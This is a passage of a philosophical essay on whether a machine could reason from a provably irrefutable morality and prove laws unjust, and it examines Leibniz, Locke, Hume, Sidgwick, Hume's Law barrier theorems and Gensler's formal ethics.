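# Could a Machine Reason from a Mathematically Irrefutable Morality, and Use It to Argue Against Unjust Laws?

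## The proposal and the ideas it rests on

Machine ethics is the study of how to make machines behave morally. Much work in the field has modest aims, such as building a program that handles one kind of decision about as well as a decent person would. A more ambitious proposal is that a machine can reason morally only if its morality has the same status as mathematics, with principles proved from starting points nobody can reasonably deny. The political hope is that such a machine could prove that a wicked law is wicked, much as Euclid proved that there is no largest prime number.

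The proposal combines three claims. The irrefutability claim is that a machine that reasons morally needs a morality nobody can refute. The ranking claim is that this morality must say which of two actions is better. The unjust-law claim is that the machine could use this morality to show that a law is evil. A person can hold one of these claims and reject the others. An economist may rank policies by a formula without thinking the formula is irrefutable, and a lawyer may argue that a statute violates a right without ranking any actions.

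The technology entrepreneur Nova Spivack (2025) claims in *Logical Foundations for Ethical AI* that core ethical principles follow from rationality alone and are "as irrefutable as mathematical theorems". The motive is safety, since a machine clever enough to examine its own rules may find them arbitrary and reason its way out of them, but it cannot reason its way to 2 + 2 = 5. In Spivack's proposal, the machine estimates the expected value of each option for everyone affected and chooses the highest-valued one that passes certain tests, including preventing harm to conscious beings. Spivack only hints at the claim about unjust laws, writing that the principles "supersede any instructions that contradict them", but this refers to instructions that people give to a machine, not to statutes.

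Someone who opposes a law has good reason to want a proof that it is unjust. Suppose a government decrees that when a rebel escapes, the police will imprison the rebel's family. A critic who calls the decree unjust is offering an opinion, and the government has its own opinion and the police to enforce it. With a proof, the critic could show that anyone who accepts the premises but denies the conclusion contradicts himself, whatever office he holds. In *The Logic of Leibniz*, first published in French in 1901, Louis Couturat (2012) writes that people may choose their premises freely, but once they have assumed them they "are no longer masters of the consequences". The government could therefore still avoid the conclusion by rejecting the premises.

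### The vocabulary of proof

The critic's argument against this imaginary Hostage Decree might run as follows:

1. Every law that punishes people for what someone else did is unjust.
2. The Hostage Decree punishes people for what someone else did.
3. Therefore the Hostage Decree is unjust.

An axiom is a statement that a system takes as given without proof, like lines 1 and 2. A theorem is a statement that follows from the axioms by the rules of logic, like line 3. An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. This argument is valid, and would be even if the decree had never existed. An argument is sound if it is valid and all its premises are true, which is a much harder standard to meet. If the police imprison only relatives who hid the rebel, line 2 is false and the argument is unsound. Line 1 can also be disputed, since many people see nothing unjust in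 a law that fines parents for a child's vandalism.

A system is consistent if no one can derive a contradiction from it. Suppose the critic also believes that no law passed by an elected parliament is unjust, and then learns that an elected parliament passed the Hostage Decree. The critic's beliefs now imply that the decree is both unjust and not unjust. In ordinary logic every statement follows from a contradiction, so the critic's system also "proves" that every law is just and that every law is unjust.

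A complete system proves or disproves every statement in its language. The critic's original axioms fall far short of that, because they settle nothing about a night-time curfew. (A complete ranking is something else, a ranking that compares every pair of options.)

A proof assistant is a program, such as Isabelle or Lean, that checks every step of a formal proof. It would accept the argument above, but it would just as readily accept one that starts from "no law that an elected parliament passes is unjust" and concludes that the decree is not unjust. Spivack hopes that proof assistants will one day verify ethical principles and so give "unprecedented alignment certainty". They can certify that a conclusion follows from the axioms, but not that the axioms are true.

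Spivack's main theorem shows how much that leaves open. It concludes that cooperation gives an agent the best chance of continued existence. Let *R* be the probability, between 0 and 1, that a hostile act brings retaliation. A hostile agent then survives *n* encounters with probability (1 − *R*)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, while a cooperative agent's chance "remains stable". If *R* is 0.1, the hostile agent has about a 0.5 per cent chance of surviving fifty encounters.

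The arithmetic is right, but the result depends on the assumptions that every retaliation is fatal, that *R* never changes and that cooperators run no comparable risk. If *R* changes, the result can fail. For example, if the aggressor grows stronger, so that the chance of retaliation falls from 1/4 to 1/9 to 1/16 and so on, its probability of surviving forever is one half. If the victims cannot retaliate, *R* is zero and the theorem does not apply. This is a problem for using the theorem against laws, because oppressive laws often fall on people who cannot retaliate.

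Spivack gives a second argument for protecting the weak. Conscious beings are unique stores of information, rational agents value information, and its destruction is irreversible, so rational agents must preserve conscious beings. The argument's moral content lies in the word "value". Spivack's test for such principles is whether a rational agent could reject them without contradiction, and it seems that one could. An agent might prize the information in a railway timetable and care nothing for the information in a person. That would be monstrous, but it is hard to find a contradiction in it.

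Philosophers disagree about whether moral axioms can be true. Moral realists hold that some moral statements are true whatever anyone thinks of them. On their view, "slavery is wrong" was true even in societies where nearly everybody approved of slavery. Moral anti-realists deny this. Some think the sentence expresses disapproval, some think it is true only relative to an outlook, and some think all such sentences are false. For a realist, the argument against the Hostage Decree may be sound, meaning that its premises are true and its conclusion follows from them. An anti-realist can still use it with anyone who accepts line 1. Spivack tries to stay out of the dispute by asking for "only logical consistency", but a moral code that permits taking hostages can also be consistent.

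### Earlier versions of the idea

The hope of settling moral disputes by proof is at least three centuries old. The German philosopher and mathematician Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz (1646–1716) planned a written language, the "universal characteristic", in which each simple idea would have its own sign and each complex idea a combination of signs. People would reason by manipulating the signs according to fixed rules, as in algebra, and a fallacy would appear as a calculation error. Couturat recounts that Leibniz expected to find quick checks on an argument, like those taught in school for long multiplication. Two philosophers who disagreed would take up their pens and say "Let us calculate!" In a 1685 version quoted on the history-of-mathematics site MacTutor, Leibniz wrote that the point of the method was that "we can find our error at a glance". He meant it to cover morals, and wrote in a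 1677 letter that the characteristic would let people reason in ethics more or less as they do in geometry.

Leibniz never finished the language, but he did start on its moral vocabulary. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Leibniz*, he defined the obligatory as what is necessary for a virtuous man, the permitted as what is possible for him, and the forbidden as what is impossible for him. These definitions let the known logic of necessity apply to obligation. For example, whatever is necessary is possible, so whatever is obligatory is permitted.

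All the moral content, however, comes from the description of the virtuous man, who strictly obeys all laws, harms nobody and is benevolent to everyone. Suppose a statute orders citizens to hand fugitives over to the executioner. If "all laws" includes statutes, the virtuous man necessarily hands the fugitive over, because he obeys, and cannot possibly do so, because he harms nobody. The act is then both obligatory and forbidden, hence both permitted and not permitted, so the system is inconsistent. Reading "laws" as "just laws" could repair it, but then somebody must already know which laws are just. The calculation therefore fails when applied to unjust laws, which it is supposed to help a machine argue against.

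John Locke (1632–1704), the English philosopher, thought moral proof was possible without any new notation. According to Philosophy Pages' *A Guide to Locke's Essay*, he reasoned that the mind puts together moral ideas such as murder or obligation itself, so it can define them exactly and trace the relations between them with certainty. A definition of gold, by contrast, may leave something out, because gold exists whether or not anyone has defined it. Locke blamed the slow progress of ethics on the lack of good diagrams and on partisan feeling. As an example of a certain moral truth, he gave "Where there is no Property, there is no Injustice", which he wrote is as certain as anything in Euclid.

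The proof uses only two definitions. Locke defines property as a right to something, and injustice is the violation of such a right. Where nobody has a right to anything, no right can be violated, so there is no injustice.

David Hume, in *Of the academical or sceptical philosophy*, the closing part of a book of 1748, picked out this very example. A person may define "hypotenuse" and "square" as exactly as he likes and still not know Pythagoras's theorem until he has worked through a train of reasoning. To be convinced of Locke's proposition he need only hear the terms defined. Hume called it "nothing but a more imperfect definition", and went on to say that demonstration belongs to quantity and number alone. The larger conclusion looks too strong. A logic puzzle about which of five neighbours keeps the dog can take an hour of strict deduction, and need not involve any arithmetic. Against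 Locke's example, though, the criticism holds. (It is separate from the is–ought gap, Hume's more famous claim that no moral conclusion follows by logic from purely factual premises.)

The trouble becomes practical when someone applies the maxim to a law. If a statute confiscates the houses of a religious minority, its opponents can argue that the owners have a right to their houses, so taking them is unjust. The government can reply that the statute has ended that right, so there is no property and therefore no injustice. Both sides can accept Locke's sentence, so it helps neither. A slaveholder can also accept it and complain that emancipation violates his property. Locke's companion example, "No Government allows absolute Liberty", has the same problem. It follows from defining government as society under rules that require conformity and absolute liberty as doing whatever one pleases,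 so it is equally true of a republic and a tyranny.

The maxim lacks a premise about which rights people actually have. Locke believed that human reason could discover one in a moral law laid down by God. But, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Locke's Moral Philosophy* points out, his political writings rely on this law without examining how anyone comes to know it, and he never produced the demonstrative ethics he had advertised, although his friend William Molyneux pressed him twice in the autumn and winter of 1693 and the philosopher Catharine Trotter Cockburn appealed to him in print in 1702. Philosophy Pages also reports that he distrusted any attempt to deduce morality from a fixed list of supposedly indubitable first principles, so he does not fully support the idea of building morality on axioms. In the twentieth century the American philosopher Alan Gewirth tried to derive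 the missing premise about rights from the nature of action itself.

In *Ethical machines*, the British statistician I. J. Good (1986) describes a system that would read what people have written about ethics, infer consistent frameworks from it and deduce their practical consequences. He thought simple rules like Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics, which forbid a robot to harm a human, were too crude for questions of quantity, such as how to share scarce resources. A very intelligent machine might instead maximise expected utility. For each action, it would multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results, then choose the action with the highest total. Good listed what such a machine would first have to estimate, including how to compare one person's welfare with another's and how much weight to give future generations and non-human organisms.

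This is a version of the ranking claim without the irrefutability claim. Good did not think human beings had to solve ethics before building the machine, because it could extract principles from human behaviour and argument. But its principles would then depend on what it read. If it read the legal writings of a slave society, it might well extract a perfectly consistent framework that justified slavery.

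### What kind of machine, and where its values come from

James Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth College, drew up the classification that people in machine ethics still use. *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (Moor, 2009) defines an ethical impact agent as any machine whose operation has moral consequences, such as the robot camel jockeys in Qatar that reduced the exploitation of child riders. An implicit ethical agent has safety built into its design, as a cash machine does when it checks an account before paying out. An explicit ethical agent can identify moral information in a variety of situations, work out what should be done, and find a reasonable resolution when principles conflict. A full ethical agent can do all this and has consciousness, intentionality (thoughts that are about things) and free will, as a normal adult human does. *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* (Moor,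 2007) allows that implicit and explicit agents may sometimes differ only in degree.

The proposed machine must be an explicit ethical agent, because arguing against a law requires it to handle moral principles and give reasons. It does not have to be conscious, and if Moor is right, it does not need an irrefutable morality either. He supposes for the sake of argument that no algorithm can determine what to do in every situation, and observes that people still act ethically. A robot could follow whatever procedure they follow. Moor would judge the robot by its justifications. If they were at least as persuasive as those of good human decision-makers, that would be evidence that the robot was competent in that area of decision-making.

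This objection to the irrefutability claim is hard to answer, since everyone who has reasoned well about right and wrong has done so without a proved morality. A defender can still argue more narrowly that the machine needs an irrefutable morality to bind its opponents, even if it can reason without one. Moor's robot would offer a good argument in the debate over the Hostage Decree, but the government could treat the argument as one more opinion.

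Current language models, the systems behind chatbots, get their values from training, not from a proof. A developer first trains the model to predict the next piece of text in a huge body of human writing, and the model picks up moral vocabulary and common moral judgements and disagreements in the process. Next, people or other models compare its answers, and further training makes the preferred kind of answer more likely. Some developers also write down principles and train the model to follow them, as Anthropic does in the method it calls Constitutional AI. Spivack objects that such principles are human preferences rather than logical necessities. Yet the example implementation in the same paper is a system prompt, a block of text that a developer places before the conversation, containing the axioms and theorems. The model receives these as another set of instructions. It can write out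 a derivation from the axioms, and a proof assistant could check a formal version of it, but the model's tendency to accept the axioms comes from its training and the prompt.

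## Deciding what would make a moral system irrefutable

A moral system could be irrefutable in at least five senses, which run roughly from weak to strong:

| Standard | What would meet it | What it would give the critic of a law |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Nobody can derive a contradiction from the system | The critic does not refute himself |
| Validity | Every conclusion follows from the axioms by logic | An opponent who accepts the axioms must accept the conclusion |
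| Self-evidence | Anyone who understands the axioms and thinks carefully sees that they are true | The critic does not have to prove the axioms |
| Self-defeating denial | Anyone who denies an axiom relies on it in doing so | An opponent has no coherent way to reject the axioms |
| Universal persuasion | Every possible mind accepts the argument | The critic has no opponents left |

The other standards are worth little without consistency, since a contradiction proves everything.

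### Consistency and validity

A monstrous system can be perfectly consistent. Consider a moral code with two rules:

1. It is permissible to enslave anyone born north of the river.
2. It is wrong to enslave anyone born anywhere else.

Nobody was born both north of the river and elsewhere, so no one can derive a contradiction from the rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Skepticism* notes that any belief, however ridiculous, fits into some coherent set of beliefs.

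Requiring consistency does at least expose hypocrites. If the enslavers' constitution also declares that it is wrong to enslave anybody, their code contradicts itself and they have to give up one of its claims. But logic doesn't determine which one, and they can simply delete that declaration.

Validity does not improve the code either. If Anna was born north of the river, the code validly implies that enslaving her is permissible. A valid argument commits people to its conclusion only if they already accept its premises, and the logician Lewis Carroll questioned even that.

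In Carroll's *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895), the Tortoise accepts two statements from a proof in Euclid: (A) things equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and (B) two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing. It will not accept the conclusion, (Z) that the two sides are equal to each other, because it has not yet granted (C) that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise grants C when Achilles asks, but accepting Z then requires a further statement, (D) that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. Months later Achilles is still adding statements, and the Tortoise has counted a thousand and one steps and says there are several million to come.

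Achilles' mistake is to treat a rule of inference as one more premise. Drawing a conclusion is an act, which a reasoner must still perform however many beliefs he adds. Nobody published a response to the dialogue in Carroll's lifetime, according to Abeles and Moktefi's (2017) introduction to *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, but philosophers of logic now treat it as a classic.

A government could copy the Tortoise by granting both premises of the argument against the Hostage Decree and still refusing to conclude that the decree is unjust. But it can't give up this kind of inference altogether, because its courts convict people by reasoning from "the law forbids this" and "he did this" to "he is guilty", and every defendant could refuse that conclusion in the same way.

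It is harder to know whether a moral argument is valid than whether a mathematical proof is. In *Morality Isn't Logical*, the computer engineer Wei Dai argues that people have no method for verifying moral proofs. Once somebody has verified a mathematical proof in a consistent system, nobody needs to worry that a proof of the opposite will turn up, but people overturn moral arguments with other moral arguments all the time. Dai suspects that someone thinking about fairness may just be "taking a random walk", because they could reach different conclusions if they heard the same arguments in a different order or were in a different mood.

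In *The Morality Machine*, the philosophy teacher Phil Badger (2014) describes having students rank a set of moral principles and then apply their ranking to hard cases. "The result was mayhem", because frustrated players most often wanted to rewrite the ranking for each case according to how they felt about it. Badger eventually persuaded most of them to put respect for people's deepest commitments first and reducing suffering second. Some then wanted to insert a rule against causing suffering, so that nobody could divert a runaway trolley onto one person to save five. Badger asked whether they would still refuse if the one person would only lose a foot. If not, the rule must forbid only "significant" suffering, and somebody has to decide what counts as significant. Badger ends by conceding that moral judgement "is not like mathematics". This is a teacher's recollection, not a controlled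 experiment, but it fits what Dai describes.

A reader of Dai's essay replied that mathematics once looked just as bad. The Pythagoreans did not define their terms carefully and split over whether irrational numbers exist, yet rigorous mathematics came later. Dai answered that careful reasoning about morality might be possible, but nobody knows how to do it yet, and it may prove impossible. The reader's reply seems right at least about the steps of an argument, since a proof assistant can check those regardless of anyone's mood.

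### Why every proof stops somewhere

Suppose the critic of the Hostage Decree tries to prove that it is unjust to punish people for what someone else did. The proof needs a premise, perhaps that nobody deserves to suffer for something he did not choose. A doubter can ask for a proof of that premise, and then for a proof of whatever supports it. The chain of reasons must go on forever, return to a claim it has already used, or stop at an unproved assumption. This is the regress problem, which the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science also calls Agrippa's trilemma. The dispute was already old when Aristotle wrote about it in *Posterior Analytics*. He described one group that concluded that nobody understands anything and another that thought everything can be demonstrated, and he rejected both views.

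The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out a version aimed at morality, in which a sceptic closes the exits one by one:

- Purely factual premises will not justify a moral belief, because of the is–ought gap.
- Premises about rationality or impartiality will not do it either, because rival theories of rationality lead to contrary moral conclusions, which suggests that they were never morally neutral.
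- A moral belief therefore needs a moral premise, which needs another, and the regress begins.

The sceptic concludes that nobody is ever justified in believing anything about morality.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion must reject a premise, and philosophers disagree about which one. Intuitionists say that some moral beliefs need no support from other beliefs. Coherentists say that beliefs can support one another as a body. Infinitists, as described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinitism in Epistemology*, accept that the chain of reasons never ends. People who meet a valid argument for something they find incredible usually look for a premise to reject. A government that believes in its law will do the same, so a valid argument may not be enough to defeat it.

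Mathematics escapes the regress no better than morality does. nLab's *Münchhausen trilemma* applies the problem to the foundations of mathematics, where the axioms are the unjustified stopping point. It would therefore be unfair to dismiss a moral system merely because it has unproved axioms. But mathematicians can study both Euclid's geometry and the different one they get by dropping his axiom about parallel lines, while two groups with different axioms about slavery cannot both get their way in the same country.

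### Better places to stop

If a proof has to stop somewhere, an obvious truth would be a good place. The English philosopher Henry Sidgwick (1838–1900) worked out what "obvious" would have to mean. Sidgwick, in *Methods of Ethics*, first published in 1874, gives four tests for a proposition that seems self-evident:

1. Its terms are clear and precise.
2. It still seems self-evident after careful reflection, so that nobody is mistaking a strong feeling or a familiar opinion for an insight.
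3. It does not conflict with anything else that seems self-evident.
4. Nobody denies it whose judgement is as trustworthy as one's own.

Sidgwick found that the maxims of ordinary morality generally fail, because people who agree on a vague maxim disagree once somebody makes it precise. For example, nearly everyone will say that people should not suffer for what others did, but they disagree about whether a court may fine a company for its managers' fraud when the money comes from shareholders who knew nothing about it.

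Other principles, which Sidgwick called "sham-axioms", pass only because they are empty. "We ought to give every man his own" gives no real guidance, because "his own" means whatever it is right for him to have. Locke's maxim about property and injustice has much the same defect.

A few principles survived. One, about justice, holds that if it would be wrong for B to treat A in some way, it is also wrong for A to treat B that way, unless a difference in their natures or circumstances gives a reasonable ground for it. Another holds that one ought not to prefer one's own lesser good to the greater good of someone else. Sidgwick thought these as evident as the axiom that equals added to equals make equals, but admitted that they are too abstract to settle particular duties. The enslavers can say that birth north of the river is a difference in circumstances, but they must then explain why it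 is a reasonable ground for slavery. Sidgwick claimed only that the principle of justice shifts the burden of proof in this way.

The test about disagreement is harder to pass than the others. Many thoughtful parents deny that they should weigh a stranger's good equally with their own child's. Sidgwick replied that people usually do the most good by looking after those close to them, but this does not answer a parent who would put her child first even when it did less good. By his own account, such a conflict between equally trustworthy minds should leave him in "a state of neutrality". A slaveholder's disagreement might likewise seem enough to defeat an axiom against slavery. His financial interest in the answer is a reason to trust his judgement less, but a critic of slavery who says so is arguing about who is reliable, and the axiom no longer rests on its self-evidence alone.

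An axiom would be harder to reject if people had to use it to deny it. The classic example is the principle of non-contradiction, that a statement and its denial cannot both be true. Aristotle says in the *Metaphysics* that not everything can be demonstrated, but that a person who denies this principle refutes himself if he says anything meaningful. If he says "this is a man", he must mean that it is a man rather than not a man, which relies on the principle. If he says nothing, Aristotle considers him "no better than a vegetable", and there is nobody to argue with. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle on Non-contradiction* explains that, in Aristotle's view, inquiry, reasoning and communication are impossible without the principle.

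The enslavers can accept non-contradiction and still keep their slaves, so meeting this standard in ethics requires a principle with moral content that is just as hard to deny. Alan Gewirth tried to find one by starting from what anyone who acts at all must accept. A philosopher may also object that a belief can be indispensable and false. For example, someone choosing dinner may have to assume that the choice is open, even if physics settled it long ago. This matters less in a dispute over a law, since an opponent who cannot do without a premise is in no position to reject it.

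### Convincing every possible mind

The most ambitious hope is for an argument that would convince any mind at all. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, argues in *No Universally Compelling Arguments* (2008) that there is none. He first points out that even if we consider only minds that a trillion bits can describe, a claim about all of them has about two to the trillionth power chances to be false. This proves little by itself, because some claims hold for far larger sets. For example, no computer program, however long, can work out for every program whether it will ever stop running.

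Yudkowsky's other argument is better. He imagines a mind containing a transistor that outputs +3 volts when the mind accepts an argument. An engineer could build a near copy with an extra mechanism (in his example, a little grey man under a trapdoor) that switches the output to −3 volts at that moment. The copy would reject the argument, however good it was. Yudkowsky writes that "compulsion is not a property of arguments" but of the minds that process them. Appealing to a mind with no assumptions wouldn't help, because a mind stripped of everything it reasons with couldn't respond to arguments at all.

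No moral system can therefore persuade every possible mind, but neither can mathematics or science. *No Universally Compelling Arguments in Math or Science* (2013) observes that some possible minds would reject the inference from "if A then B" and "A" to "B", as Carroll's Tortoise does. Others would expect whatever has happened most often to stop happening, so they would treat a method's past failures as evidence that it will work next time. A possible creationist who would never change his mind is no reason to conclude that the Earth has no definite age, and a possible mind that no moral argument could persuade is likewise no reason to conclude that there is no moral truth.

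One reader commented that this misses what worries people, which is that a very intelligent machine that wanted only to make paperclips might never come to value life or justice, even though any sufficiently sane and intelligent mind would come to accept relativity. The worry rests on the orthogonality thesis, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's claim that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong calls the thesis false if taken literally, because a machine whose goal is to become less capable will not stay capable for long. He defends a narrower version that excludes such goals and any that are too complicated to pursue.

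"Intelligence" here means skill at achieving goals. Armstrong argues that anyone who denies the thesis has to name a goal that no capable machine could have, even if a whole society spent a million years trying to build a machine with that goal. It is hard to believe that any ordinary goal, however nasty, would be impossible in this way. He claims only that high intelligence puts very little constraint on goals, not that he has proved people could build a machine with any goal they liked.

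The thesis is about what an agent wants, so it does not rule out moral knowledge. A paperclip machine could check a proof that slavery is wrong, accept every line and still keep making paperclips. An official who signs arrest warrants under the Hostage Decree could likewise accept a moral proof and keep signing them.

The contrary view is that any conscious agent would act morally if it knew enough. The argument begins with an agent that can feel good and bad. True beliefs generally help it get what it wants, so it learns to reason reliably and to act on its reasoning. If it can press a button now to spare itself terrible pain later, it does. Now suppose the button would spare a stranger the same pain instead, and the agent will feel neither guilt nor sympathy whatever it does. In both cases, the agent feels no pain while deciding and acts on its reasoning about how bad the pain would be,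 so it should press the button for the stranger too. If it suspects that nothing matters, it loses nothing by acting as if suffering matters.

The argument depends on the step from one's own pain to a stranger's. An agent that presses the button only for itself may know exactly how bad the stranger's pain will be and not care, and it is hard to say what fact it has missed. The point about nothing mattering also has a gap, because it would equally favour a theory on which suffering is good, unless the agent already finds the humane theory more likely. The claim is also hard to test, because its defender can say that any cruel official did not know enough. And it covers only conscious agents. A language model's first round of training includes a great deal of text about suffering, but the resulting model will still continue a hateful passage with more hateful text.

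### The standard that an argument against a law needs

A critic of the Hostage Decree only has to convince a particular audience, such as a court, a parliament, or the police officers who have to make the arrests. The argument must be valid and its premises consistent, and the audience must be unable to reject the premises without also giving up something they are unwilling to abandon. A judge who denies that guilt is personal loses the usual reason for acquitting a man whose brother committed the crime. A judge who allows an exception for emergencies gives up less, so the critic has to show that the exception would also excuse things the judge condemns.

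This standard does not require certainty about the axioms. Yudkowsky's *Could Anything Be Right?* (2008) recommends starting from the moral judgements one already has, treating none as unquestionable, and using some to examine the others. Under this standard, the same argument can succeed with one audience and fail with another. A dictator who already imprisons anyone he wants loses nothing by denying that guilt is personal. His police officers may have more to lose by denying it, if they would call it a crime for someone to lock up their own families. Finding out whether such arguments change people's minds requires experiments.

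## Choosing the axioms

In the argument against the Hostage Decree, the word "unjust" appears in the conclusion and in the first premise, which condemns every law that punishes people for what someone else did. The other premise only describes the decree. A critic can't drop the moral premise and argue from facts alone, even though people agree about facts more easily. Suppose everyone accepts that the decree puts children in prison and has not reduced the number of rebels. The government can still ask why that makes it unjust. If the critic answers that laws ought not to harm children for nothing, he has added another moral premise.

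### From "is" to "ought"

Hume complained in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739) that writers on morality begin by establishing that God exists or by describing human affairs, and then suddenly offer "no proposition that is not connected with an ought, or an ought not". He wanted them to explain how they could deduce claims about what ought to be from claims about what is. Many philosophers think this deduction is impossible, a view known as the is–ought gap or Hume's Law. If they are right, a system with only factual axioms cannot prove a moral theorem.

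Put that simply, however, the claim is false. In 1960, the New Zealand logician A. N. Prior published counterexamples that use only ordinary logic. Pigden (2025) reduces them to two arguments in *Barriers to Entailment*, a review of Gillian Russell's book of the same name.

*Tea Is Common*

1. Tea is a common drink in England.
2. Therefore either tea is a common drink in England or every New Zealander ought to be shot.

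*Tea Is Rare*

1. Tea is not a common drink in England.
2. Either tea is a common drink in England or every New Zealander ought to be shot.
3. Therefore every New Zealander ought to be shot.

Both arguments are valid, and Prior points out that one of them must draw a moral conclusion from non-moral premises. Which one depends on whether the "either … or" statement is moral. If it is, Tea Is Common goes from a fact to a moral conclusion. If it is not, Tea Is Rare goes from two non-moral premises to the conclusion that every New Zealander ought to be shot.

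A critic of a law cannot use this trick. The "either … or" statement is true because tea is popular, whatever anyone ought to do, and a reasoner could extract the moral half only by denying that tea is popular. Another counterexample, which George Mavrodes published in 1964, is more useful. Many philosophers hold that "ought" implies "can", so that nobody has a duty to do the impossible. If they are right, the fact that a person cannot do something entails that he has no duty to do it. Suppose the Hostage Decree also orders families to hand over the rebel within an hour, and a family has no idea where he is. That fact alone would entail that they have no duty to hand him over, but it would not show that the decree is unjust. The principle is also disputed. In PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, from a 2020 poll of professional philosophers, 63 per cent of those who answered accepted or leaned towards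 it, and 28 per cent rejected or leaned against it.

### What the barrier theorems prove

Three philosophers have proved repaired versions of Hume's Law. Charles Pigden's 1989 version starts from the idea that the conclusion of a valid argument contains only what is already in the premises. If a moral word appears in the conclusion but in none of the premises, any other expression of the same grammatical type could replace it and the argument would still be valid. For example, the premise of Tea Is Common equally supports "either tea is a common drink in England or every New Zealander is a hedgehog".

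A critic can reject Pigden's assumption that "ought" is an ordinary word like "hedgehog". In deontic logic, which has operators for "it is obligatory that" and "it is permitted that", "ought" is part of the logical vocabulary, like "not" and "all". Pigden concedes that his approach has to deny that deontic logic is really logic.

Gerhard Schurz (1997) accepts "ought" as a logical word. He proves, for a broad class of deontic logics, that if an "ought" conclusion follows from premises without any "ought", it still follows whatever comes after the "ought". The Tea Is Common argument would be just as valid if its conclusion said that New Zealanders ought to be pampered. The proof requires a list of moral words fixed in advance, and people who deny the is–ought gap often disagree about that list. Calling an act "cruel", for example, seems both to describe it and to condemn it. According to Pigden,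 the proof also applies only to logics without bridging principles, such as "ought implies can", that connect facts to obligations.

In *How to Prove Hume's Law*, Russell avoids the list by looking at what could make a sentence false. Her models contain a set of possible worlds, some of which are "superb". "It ought to be that *p*" is true when *p* holds in every superb world. A sentence is normative if changing only which worlds count as superb can turn it from true to false, and descriptive otherwise.

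The fact that the police imprison rebels' families does not entail that they ought not to. A model with two worlds shows this. The police imprison families in the actual world but not in the other. If only the other world is superb, it is true that they ought not to. If only the actual world is superb, the police still imprison families, but the moral claim is false.

Russell's theorem generalises this. Descriptive premises never entail a normative conclusion unless their truth guarantees that the conclusion stays true however one reassigns the superb worlds. Tea Is Common falls under the exception, because changing which worlds are superb cannot make tea unpopular. The premises of Tea Is Rare are not all descriptive, because the truth of its "either … or" statement depends on which worlds are superb. Mavrodes's argument also falls under the exception, because an act that happens in no possible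 world happens in no superb one.

The exception covers every valid argument from descriptive premises, so the theorem does not rule any of them out. It does imply that any "ought" that follows from facts alone holds on every moral standard the model allows, including the government's. A critic therefore cannot use such a conclusion to show that the government's standard is wrong.

In *Comments on Greg Restall & Gillian Russell’s “Barriers to Implication”*, Vranas (2010) objected to an earlier theorem, arguing that Hume's Law is false because "A is necessary" entails "A is obligatory". This entailment holds in Russell's logic, since whatever is true in all worlds is true in all the superb ones, but the exception now covers it.

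A moral realist can reject another assumption, that we can change which worlds are superb without changing the facts. If cruelty is necessarily wrong, no world full of hostages could have been superb. Pigden replies that even if facts and values are necessarily connected, the connection is not a truth of logic. Anyone who uses it in a proof must state it as a premise, and that premise is a moral axiom.

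The theorems do not show that moral axioms are never true. Russell derives parallel barriers from the same general result. For example, premises about the past do not entail substantive conclusions about the future, and premises about particular things do not entail general laws. As Pigden points out, nobody infers from such a barrier that statements about the future are neither true nor false. A realist can still argue for an axiom by abduction, claiming that it best explains the moral judgements people find hard to give up. The forum essay *in defense of the gap* suggests that this is the only method the barrier leaves to realists. But abduction only makes an axiom plausible, which falls far short of making it irrefutable.

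### Axioms from consistency

One place to look for an axiom is the demand that people be consistent in what they believe, want and do. The American philosopher Harry Gensler built a formal ethics on it. Gensler (2017), in *Introduction to Logic*, proves in symbols that one should not combine believing an act to be wrong with doing it. Write O¬A for "you ought not to do A" and !A for the command "do A" (Gensler uses underlining for commands). The proof then runs:

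1. Suppose you believe O¬A and also act in order to do A.
2. Acting in order to do A means accepting the command !A.
3. O¬A implies the command !¬A, "don't do A", so your belief commits you to that as well.
4. !A and !¬A contradict each other, so the combination is inconsistent.

Gensler's rule is worded "don't combine," so a man whose belief and conduct clash can follow it by changing either. Under the rule "if you believe an act is wrong, don't do it," a man who believes it wrong to treat people fairly would have to go on treating them unfairly.

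His golden rule has the same form. *The Golden Rule*, a chapter of Gensler's *Formal Ethics* (1996), words it as "Treat others only as you consent to being treated in the same situation". It needs two further axioms, that one must make similar judgements about similar cases and that one must live by one's moral judgements. Write R for "it is all right that" and A(x, y) for "x does A to y". In outline, the derivation is:

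1. I act in order to do A to Y. To be consistent, I must accept R A(me, Y).
2. Similar cases call for similar judgements, so I must accept R A(Y, me) for an exactly similar situation in which Y and I have changed places.
3. If I sincerely think it all right for Y to do A to me there, I must consent to it.
4. So I am inconsistent if I do A to Y but do not consent to Y's doing A to me in the same situation.

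This has some force against the minister who signs the Hostage Decree. He cannot excuse himself by saying his own brother is loyal, because the rule requires him to suppose that his brother is a rebel. If he would not consent to prison in that case, he cannot consistently imprison the brothers of rebels.

But he might consent. A fanatic who would willingly go to prison for his brother's rebellion passes the test without changing the decree. Even a minister who fails it can become consistent by coming to accept the same treatment for himself, instead of releasing the prisoners. Gensler's axioms can therefore show that a person is inconsistent without proving that the decree is unjust.

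Gensler left this gap on purpose. He meant his formal principles to be shared by followers of rival moral theories, so they cannot decide between those theories. *Ethics and the Golden Rule* argues against reducing all of morality to the golden rule. Gensler also limits the duty to be consistent. It lapses when grief or confusion makes consistency impossible, and other duties can outweigh it. For example, we should be inconsistent if a Dr Evil would otherwise destroy the world.

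### Axioms from expert judgement

Another approach is to start with verdicts on particular cases and let a machine find a principle that fits them. The computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson have developed this method. They reject theories with a single absolute duty and follow the British philosopher W. D. Ross, who held in 1930 that people have several duties and that a stronger duty can override any of them. Ross gave no rule for deciding which duty should take precedence, so the Andersons try to learn one from cases on which ethicists agree.

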